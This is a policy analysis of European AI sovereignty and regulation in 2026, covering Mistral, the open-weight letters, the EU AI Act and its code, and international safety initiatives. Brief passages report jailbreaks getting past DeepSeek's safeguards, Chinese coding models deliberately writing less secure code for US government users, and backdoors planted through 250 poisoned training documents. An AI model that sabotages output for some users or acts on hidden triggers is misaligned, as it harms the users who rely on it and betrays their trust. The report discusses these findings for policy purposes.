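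He argues that Europe already made this mistake with the internet, when it left the big platforms and cloud services to American companies and concentrated on applications. It now pays about €260 billion a year for American cloud services and software. He thinks a repeat would be worse because a closed AI model belongs to a company, whereas nobody owned the internet's open protocols. In ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, he points out that the model determines what an application built on it can do. The model's owner can raise the price, withdraw a version or cut off access, as the June shutdown showed.

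If Europe accepts this, Mensch argues, it will get only "second tier export versions" of AI and pay trillions of euros in licence fees for them. If Europe came to spend as much on AI licences as it now spends on American cloud services and software, the total would pass €2 trillion in eight years. His figure is therefore possible, but it assumes that spending on AI grows enormously and that there is very little competition.

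The June episode gives some support to the prediction that export versions will be weaker, since American organisations regained Mythos 5 first. But Europeans regained Fable 5 at the same time as Americans, and a permanent second tier for allies would be a new policy.

El Español's *Europa y la IA* (2026) notes that Mensch's own company depends on the outcome, then answers the essay point by point. It responds to the comparison with the internet by arguing that nobody knows yet which layer of the AI stack will earn the most. If competing models become nearly interchangeable, most of the profit could go to the applications built on them. Buying foreign technology also makes sense when it creates more value than it costs, so the €260 billion is not simply a loss.

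El Español says Europe could address concerns about prices and access by using open-weight models from abroad. A company that runs one on its own machines is safe from sudden price rises and cut-offs, and can choose among several suppliers. Mensch objects that Europe would still have no control over the next generation of models. The newspaper accepts this but replies that Europe needs enough capability to avoid being at others' mercy, not control over all future innovation.

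Dependence on closed models and dependence on imported open models are both real, but losing access to new open models would have much slower effects. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights tomorrow, a German factory could keep using the copy it had. Over the following year, that copy would fall behind newer models, and the factory would have to find another supplier or pay for a closed model. Europe would have time to respond, which Anthropic's customers did not have in June, but not enough time to build a frontier developer from nothing.

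Mensch also wants models that Europe can inspect, adapt and use without restrictions to protect critical infrastructure, and he believes that countries with the best models will pull further ahead in research. El Español replies that smaller specialised models can do many critical jobs, but this is less convincing for cyber defence, where a small model may miss flaws that an attacker's better one finds. It also argues that European scientists need access to advanced AI more than they need Europe to build it, which holds only as long as they keep that access.

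Using European models would still leave some dependence on foreign suppliers, since Mistral trains on American chips. According to Epoch AI data reported in Xataka's *Solo dos años* (2026), the United States controls 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the EU less than 5%. Mensch told the French parliament in May that Europe had about two years to build its own infrastructure or become "a vassal state".

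The cost of sovereign AI in the EU is disputed. Research commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, estimates that it would cost €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro. That is more than six times the EU's own upper estimate, but less than 5% of what Europe would spend on American cloud services and software over the same period at today's rate. The investment would replace only a small part of those services, so Europe would still have to pay for most of them as well.

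Nobody can tell whether the best models will pull further ahead or become cheap and widely available, so Hazan, Benbara and Lefort, in *Cómo Europa puede ahorrar un billón de euros*, advise Europe to invest enough to keep both options open. Europe could buy chips within 18 months of having the money, but power supplies, data centres and experience in training models take five to ten years to develop, so it should start with those. This seems more sensible than betting everything on either forecast, though it would leave Europe dependent on others for some years.

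Mensch's argument is mainly about who owns the models, which is a separate problem from how good the standards are. Even a perfectly neutral safety standard would not reduce Europe's bill for American AI, and a successful European frontier model would still have to meet US standards if Congress made them a condition of sale in the US.

European customers also have to want European models. According to DCNews, the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive said the switch halved costs and improved overall performance. Asked in Berlin in November whether companies should accept a worse deal for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch denied that they had to choose, but Ecosia did have to choose between a European supplier and a better deal.

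## Do defenders of open weights and European developers want the same thing?

In July 2026 Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir in an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories did not agree on whose models people should use. Some European customers and politicians don't much mind whether their models are European.

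### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The campaign began with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. News reports then suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

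It is unclear how close the administration came to a ban. Politico's unnamed sources, cited in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, said senior officials discussed the subject on 20 July but did not seriously consider an outright ban. That is compatible with a New York Times report, cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, that the White House preferred to ban specific models on security grounds.

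On 22 July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3 and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that US export rules keep from Chinese companies. Moonshot did not respond. The public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, because of the June shutdown. Distillation from Fable could therefore have improved the last stages of K3's training, but it can hardly explain the whole model.

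There were also security arguments for restrictions. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary that American companies increasingly relied on Chinese models, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026). The Manhattan Institute has collected evidence of the risks:

- In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards. The figure for American comparison models was 8%.
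- In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government.

CAISI's result is a weak argument for a ban, because criminals can remove the safeguards from any open model and would ignore a ban. Booz Allen's result is more worrying for honest customers, who could install insecure code without noticing. But a government can address that risk by keeping such models out of its own systems. The American start-ups that opposed a ban were willing to accept extra requirements for those systems.

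### The start-ups' letter of 22 July

The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, wrote to Kratsios and the commerce secretary on behalf of 179 start-ups, according to AI Central. It asked the government not to cut American developers off from open-weight models published abroad, including Chinese ones. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that the group compared such a restriction to a tax on intelligence that would raise American companies' costs while their foreign competitors kept using the models.

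The association cited a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator, an American start-up investor that also signed. Nearly half of the companies that responded used open-weight models for most of their products, usually running them on American hosts or their own hardware. Founders who depend on open models may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Suhail Doshi, whose start-up Particle belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business. He said this would be "great for Anthropic" because the surviving companies would have to buy its models.

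The association proposed five principles. Under the first, American developers could publish their weights unless the government showed that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Another would let federal agencies set stricter requirements for models controlled by companies in adversary countries, but only in government systems and critical infrastructure. An American company that only hosted or adapted a Chinese model would not face these stricter requirements.

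This is a sensible way to deal with insecure code, though the first principle is hard to meet for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A government might struggle to prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon before anybody had used it that way.

One signatory, Proton, was European. It needs open models as much as a start-up in San Francisco does, whichever country they come from.

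### The 24 July letter

Two days later a larger group published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The launch version on Nvidia's page (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs. Constantin (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.

OpenAI signed almost at once. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July, named it among 32 signatories. Google joined over that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The list names only Google DeepMind's parent company, though some reports say Google DeepMind signed.

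By 3 August the number of signatories had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hosts the list. The later European signatories include SAP, Siemens, Nokia and Spotify. Microsoft has since closed the list, which Anthropic never signed.

The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without training one from scratch. This creates competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can adapt a model, keep control of their data and change suppliers.

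Defenders of open weights also argue that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, but the comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line and correct it for everyone. The model's developer may also not have published the training data.

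Researchers who have a model's weights can still test it as often as they like, study its internal calculations and retrain it, which is much more than a paying customer of a closed model can do. But they may miss a deliberately hidden weakness. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. The Manhattan Institute says that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but that checking for one may be impossible.

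Their third argument is that if a society relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and a few companies control a critical technology. The June shutdown of Fable 5 is a good example.

But open models can be concentrated in another way, when many are built from one family. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 models on Hugging Face that developers had made from Alibaba's Qwen family. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could survive in thousands of these, and nobody could update them all at once.

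The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", but such protections could come too late against a biological weapon.

They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and defend lawful distillation as a normal technique. They warn against "premature restrictions" but take no position on mandatory tests before release. This allowed OpenAI, which wants the US government to evaluate the most capable models, to sign. Anthropic could also have accepted much of the letter, since three days later Amodei opposed a ban while asking for mandatory tests.

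### What the signatories gain

Many of the signatories sell something that people need to use a model. Economists call such products complements, and when one becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. Suppose a customer pays $10 for a task on a closed model, including $3 for computing. A cloud company offers an open model for $4, also including $3 for computing. If the customer switches and runs twice as many tasks, the closed developer loses the sale and total spending falls from $10 to $8, but spending on computing rises from $3 to $6.

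Nvidia profits from open models because every extra model people use creates demand for its chips. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, so they earn money even when a customer chooses a model neither company trained.

Palantir sells data-analysis software to companies and governments, and a customer that pays less for the model has more left to spend on that software. On 1 July Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that charging businesses by the token had "gone completely wrong", AI Central reports. Palantir then announced that it would work with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for US government agencies.

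OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs as sceptical of open models. According to The Decoder, the New York Times later reported that both were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. If that is right, OpenAI may see no contradiction in signing, because it publishes some open models itself and would face less competition if only the Chinese ones disappeared. But the start-ups had asked the government to avoid that kind of restriction.

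The European signatories have interests too. Mistral could even profit from a ban limited to Chinese models, because American companies that wanted an open model would have fewer to choose from, and Mistral's Large 4 is now the best from outside the United States and China. Its signature is therefore some evidence that it cares about more than immediate sales. It may also have feared that a ban on Chinese models would lead to restrictions on open models from any country.

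### American leadership through open models

The letter's last sentence says that "the United States should lead in building" a future based on open models. The letter also says that open weights will strengthen "American sovereignty" and extend American technological leadership, and it doesn't mention Europe. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the letter, although Mistral offers its customers independence from American suppliers.

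China's leaders were making a similar case at the time. Fortune notes that Xi Jinping had just spoken in Shanghai for openness and against restrictions. The day before, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, had agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The United States and China would both like the rest of the world to build on their models.

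China is ahead in that contest. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's paper. All other countries, including France and Germany, shared the remaining 22.5%. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions to the use of their models. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models.

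US policy may be widening the gap. In August a group of senators wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open models. A business that has seen the US government switch off a closed American model overnight may prefer a model it can keep using.

The Manhattan Institute hopes to close the gap with its proposed trade, which would protect the leading American labs from competition law in return for scheduled open-weight releases. American companies have so far released open models irregularly, so a developer planning a product for next year can't count on another one. The institute wants American technology to become "the foundation the rest of the world builds on".

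A year earlier, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) had made a related proposal in *Position*. They argued that governments should require large labs to release small "analog" models, scaled-down versions of their best closed ones. These would give outside researchers much of what they need to study safety problems and test solutions, but they would be less useful to a business that wanted the best open model it could find.

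The Manhattan Institute's plan would help European users of open models but could hurt Mistral. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would get a regular supply of strong American models that nobody could switch off. Mistral would have to compete with free models that American labs had spent much more to train. The plan would address the complaint that a few closed companies control AI, but Europe would still depend on Americans for the next generation of models almost as much as it does now.

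### Ecosia leaves Mistral

Ecosia, a search engine in Berlin, has tried American, French and Chinese models within a short time. It first used OpenAI's, then chose Mistral's in May 2026. A few months later its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Ecosia was leaving Mistral too. According to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*, he said that Mistral's models were a year behind those of competitors, that its servers were often overloaded, and that Ecosia was simply too big a customer for the company.

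Ecosia moved to Melious, which costs about half as much and hosts open models from several developers, including the Chinese families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Guillaume Lample of Mistral offered Ecosia early access to the new Large 4, but Kroll did not seem inclined to change his mind. One customer's dissatisfaction is weak evidence about Mistral's business as a whole, and Ecosia had judged Mistral's earlier models, not Large 4.

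Kroll also disputed that Mistral was sovereign, because large international investors such as Nvidia own part of it. Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral* reports that he later said Ecosia was moving towards open models, whatever their country of origin. Melious, a German company that emphasises green energy, sends requests to European providers, so a Chinese model can answer Ecosia's users without their data going to China.

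Mistral and Ecosia both want independence, but Mistral thinks it depends on who can train the next model, while Ecosia wants to be able to switch models easily and run them on European servers. Ecosia's approach is cheaper and works today, but it depends on someone continuing to publish good weights.

### Does Europe need its own frontier models?

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen argued for relying partly on other people's models. She said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence.

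She wants European companies to use AI in factories, hospitals, farming, energy grids and defence. Many already do. In August she told French employers that European businesses were adopting AI at about the same pace as American ones, according to The National (2026).

Companies that build applications can do well under this approach. Legora, a Swedish company run by Max Junestrand, sells lawyers AI software built on other companies' models. It needs good models at competitive prices, but they don't have to be trained in Europe.

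Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that von der Leyen compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and people across western Europe then mastered. The comparison suits open-weight models better than closed ones. Someone who has a model's weights can keep running it, much as a printer who owned a press could keep using it, whereas someone who rents a closed model depends on the provider to maintain access. Her strategy therefore needs either a reliable supply of open models or a guarantee of access to closed ones, and Washington has not given that guarantee.

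She did not rule out European models. In the same speech, she said Europe needed its own AI capabilities, especially for national security, and more computing power. In July, the Commission had already offered €10 billion in public money for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres.

Mensch thinks this is far too unambitious. In Berlin in November, DCNews reports, he called it "a complete trap" to build industrial AI without owning the underlying models, a view consistent with his October essay. He has a commercial interest in this position, but he isn't dismissing industrial uses, since manufacturing is Mistral's largest market and he counts Airbus among its partners. The German government has moved some way towards his view. Its new strategy focuses on industrial AI but also promises to help create at least three leading European AI labs by 2030.

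Europe's governments and its developers also disagree about safety. In her speech, von der Leyen called on companies to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase, and offered to help the leading labs slow down. Two days later, Mistral objected to the American slowdown plan. A politician who doesn't need Europe to reach the frontier can accept slower progress there more easily than a company trying to catch up can.

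### Where their interests divide

The American coalition, Mistral and Ecosia can all oppose a rule that makes it impossible to publish the weights of a capable model. All three would also be worse off if a few closed developers could set prices and decide who gets access. Their interests differ when a rule depends on where a model comes from. The table shows the likely effects of four possible rules.

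| Rule | American start-ups using open models | Mistral | European customers of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on Chinese open models | Lose cheap models | Could gain American customers | Could keep using the models, but might lose American hosts |
| Regular open releases by US labs | Gain more models | Faces stronger free competitors | Gain more models |
| European public contracts reserved for European models | Little effect | Gains customers | Public bodies might pay more or get weaker models |
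| Duty to be able to withdraw any frontier model | Lose future open frontier models | Would have to keep a frontier model closed | Lose future open frontier models |

An American ban would not directly bind a Berlin company like Ecosia, but it could make new models harder to get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Washington could impose sanctions on companies that steal American technology. If it sanctioned Moonshot, Hugging Face, which is based in New York, might have to stop hosting Moonshot's new models. Ecosia could keep its existing copies and look for newer models on Chinese websites.

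The Europeans could also miss out on protections the July campaign helps win. The start-ups' first principle protects the right of American developers to publish weights, and by one account the White House's August exemption from testing covers only American open models. If Washington keeps the exemption but limits it to American companies, Meta could publish a model without submitting it for testing, while Mistral came under pressure to submit an equally capable one. An article in Tech Policy Press argues against any such exemption, on the grounds that developers should reduce their models' risks whether or not they publish the weights.

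## Which rules do European developers and governments accept instead?

European developers already work under the EU's AI Act, whose rules on frontier models are in several ways stricter than anything in force in the United States. Their response to it is a good test of whether they object to American leadership or to frontier rules in general. Mistral fought the Act while legislators were writing it and asked for a delay just before its rules on models took effect, but then signed the code of practice that explains how to comply.

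### Mistral and the AI Act, 2023 to 2025

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI by what people used it for. Software that screened job applicants would face strict duties, for example, and a spam filter almost none. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that national governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on all the large models that other companies build on, including those with open-source licences.

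Mistral was then a few weeks old. In November, Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the models underneath them. He reasoned that if a medical product had to be safe, its maker would demand a suitable model. This works for dangers that arise in a product, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack isn't selling a product that a regulator could inspect.

France, Germany and Italy took nearly the same position in a joint paper that month. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Hugging Face asked for smaller concessions in a paper with GitHub and other open-source groups that summer. It accepted some duties for models but wanted them to be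 proportionate and to take account of how open-source developers work.

The three governments lost the main argument in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines. But the final law was much less strict than the Parliament's version. Its heaviest duties start at a level of computing power that very few models had reached by then, and it exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork. The lobbying probably helped, though Hugging Face and others had also pressed for the open-source provisions. Macron still complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

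In February 2024, weeks after the governments approved the deal, Mistral released its best model yet without publishing its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard for months that strict rules would hurt an independent, open European company. Their complaint was fair, but it doesn't refute Mistral's argument about costs, since a small company has to pay for compliance whether or not it publishes its weights.

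On 3 July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in an open letter that asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The request covered the rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, and the rules for general-purpose models, due in less than five weeks. The Commission refused on 4 July. The companies had some reason to complain about timing, though hardly enough to justify a two-year pause. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May, but the Commission published it ten weeks late, on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

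Mistral said it would sign the code almost as soon as it came out, although developers were free to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed too. Meta, which had published some of the most widely used open-weight models, refused on the grounds that the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting binding legal duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups could comment. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law. One that doesn't sign has the same duties, but has to persuade the EU's AI Office that it complies in some other way.

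Two of the chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of all sizes. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable ones. It covers four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

A signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and tests each model against that limit. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is much like one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must report the most urgent incidents, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

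These commitments are far more detailed than the White House accord. Mistral's decision to sign them shows that it can accept frontier safety rules. The decision is weaker evidence that Mistral wanted those rules, because the law would have applied anyway and the code is probably the easiest way to comply.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Free and open-source models have lighter duties than closed models, but only below that threshold.

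| Duty | Closed model below the line | Free and open-source model below the line | Any model above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks, and reducing them | No | No | Yes |
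| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model and hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption for models below the threshold helps developers less than it seems to, because those who publish a model usually release much of the exempted information anyway so that people can use it. They still have to describe their training data, which many would rather keep secret.

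Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use. Black Forest Labs charges for commercial rights to some of its published FLUX models, so those models wouldn't qualify. The guidelines also count large image generators as general-purpose models, though US state laws may not.

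The 10^25 threshold is a presumption that a developer can contest. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. It can change the threshold without new legislation, which should make it easier to keep up as computing gets cheaper.

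By the earlier rough estimate, Mistral's Large 4 could be above or below the AI Act's threshold. With a sufficiently free licence, it would have two of the seven duties in the table if it is below and all seven if it is above. The Act has no revenue test to make that increase smaller. Mistral is therefore much closer to facing the full set of duties in Europe than in California, where the thresholds are higher.

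The maximum fines are also heavier, relative to turnover, for smaller companies. The Commission can fine a general-purpose model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million, or 5% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €300 million, and €1.5 billion, or 3%, for one with a turnover of €50 billion.

The AI Act leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. Mistral has to test a model above the Act's threshold, but it does not need a public body's approval before publishing the weights. In that respect the Act is less strict than the later phase of Hassabis's plan or the agency Amodei wants. After release, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. No open-weight developer could fully obey such an order, so the Act shares one of the problems of the American proposals.

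### What is in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed large parts of the AI Act but left the rules for models in place. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards not being ready and governments being slow to set up national authorities.

| Rules | Apply from | Did the Omnibus change the date? |
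|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Only for machine-readable marks on output from older systems, due by 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
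| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from August 2027 |

The companies behind the 2025 letter therefore got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for uses such as recruitment, and none for general-purpose models. The delay helps customers such as banks and manufacturers more than it helps Mistral as a developer. The new bans matter most to companies that make image generators, such as Black Forest Labs.

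According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Office can now carry out inspections, demand information and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. It also supervises certain applications built on general-purpose models.

The Omnibus extends some relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the limits at fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Black Forest Labs, with 90 staff, is well under the employee limit. Mistral's September fundraising almost certainly put it over the balance-sheet limit, so it would have to qualify on turnover. Even if both companies qualified, neither would save much on testing a frontier model, because much of the relief concerns paperwork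 for high-risk uses.

### The September call for control

The AI Act binds only developers that offer models in the EU, and governments have spent the autumn looking for rules that apply more widely. The most ambitious text is a one-page appeal that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September with 22 endorsements, including their own. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen also signed, as did the leaders of Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

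*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. UN members should consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring governments together when models pass certain levels of ability.

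Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and measure uranium, but AI inspectors would find it much harder to account for every copy of a model, especially once its weights were public. They would have a better chance if they inspected large data centres before a developer finished training.

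This appeal's position on testing goes further than OpenAI's September proposal and is close to what Amodei wants. Two of Europe's most powerful politicians therefore support the kind of mandatory testing that open-weight developers fear. But Hindustan Times notes that the appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch. Without a threshold, Mistral cannot tell whether the tests would apply to its models. The appeal does not mention open weights.

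### France's G7 testing group

France preferred to start with a smaller group of countries. At Évian in June, Macron said the democracies' agencies should first learn to work together on security and cybersecurity, AP reported. The G7 leaders agreed there to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts study the effects of frontier models on banks and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. France, which chairs the G7 this year, then proposed a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents.

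Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She told the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach, would not join a statement with the other six countries, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, also reports that an unnamed White House official called the French plan vague, worried about needless bureaucracy, and pointed to President Trump's own Super Intelligence Force.

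After the G7 digital ministers' meeting on 20 October, France published a statement in its own name as chair. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the statement mentions a high-level expert group only as an option. The statement suggests voluntary work with developers and independent experts, and the use of existing bodies, including the international standards organisations, the OECD, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national testing institutes.

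The G7 already has four working groups that deal with parts of the subject, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. A new group to connect them would have been useful if a model caused an emergency that affected banks and power stations at once, but it would have had no testers of its own and might have just added a fifth set of meetings.

France plans to raise the idea again in December. Until then, Le Hénanff wants to pursue it in Europe with INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, and Inria, its public computer science institute. These institutes can download and test open-weight models without permission, but they need a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. An evaluation scheme without American support could therefore examine Mistral's models more thoroughly than OpenAI's, unless OpenAI cooperated voluntarily.

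### The Paris Call

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered for something similar on 9 November, when they signed the Paris Call after an online meeting led by Macron. Ten companies signed, according to the Canadian government's list in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some reports give the number as seven, but that was how many companies were at the meeting. Six governments also signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

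The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that participants agreed on the need for predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick results on transparency and incident reporting. Policymakers, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, starting from existing ones. The declaration lists the September appeal among the efforts it builds on. It also says that no country, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, which would conflict with Washington setting the standards by itself.

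ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the commitments:

- Evaluations will look at cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. The signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public collection.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to interrupt their operation.
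- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The public collection could help smaller developers. A bank unsure about Mistral could use it to compare Mistral's results with OpenAI's, without relying on either company's marketing or an American certificate.

An open-weight developer can interrupt a model's operation only where it hosts the model itself, so Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face may have read the promise to do so as covering only their own services. A promise that nobody enforces is also easy to sign, and the Élysée's announcement gives no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026).

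Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the declaration's contents but told Global News that such promises do not work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Global News counts Japan among the first governments to endorse the declaration, but Japan is not on Canada's list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended and said afterwards that countries might monitor models in different ways.

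The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did Britain, which also took part. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the only binding frontier AI law among them. The National reported on 4 December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation when Britain chairs the G20 next year.

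### The European and American designs compared

| Design | Who sets the tests | Who may join | Open models | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers, following a code by independent experts; the AI Office supervises | Covers any developer that offers a model in the EU | Lighter duties below 10^25 operations | The law is; the code is voluntary |
| September appeal | Governments, and perhaps a new international institution | Any country | Not mentioned | No |
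| France's G7 group | G7 governments, using existing networks | G7 members | No separate treatment reported | No |
| Paris Call | Governments, researchers and developers together | Governments, companies and other organisations | No separate treatment reported | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | A US body, with help from the leading labs at first | Developers of frontier models | Same tests as closed models | Later, as a condition of sale in the US |
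| Altman's forum | A US-led forum | Countries and companies that follow its rules | Unclear | Only through access to American models |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The European-led designs give outsiders more say over the tests than the American ones do. On open models, only the AI Act is better than the American designs, and Mistral wanted to postpone that law's rules for models.

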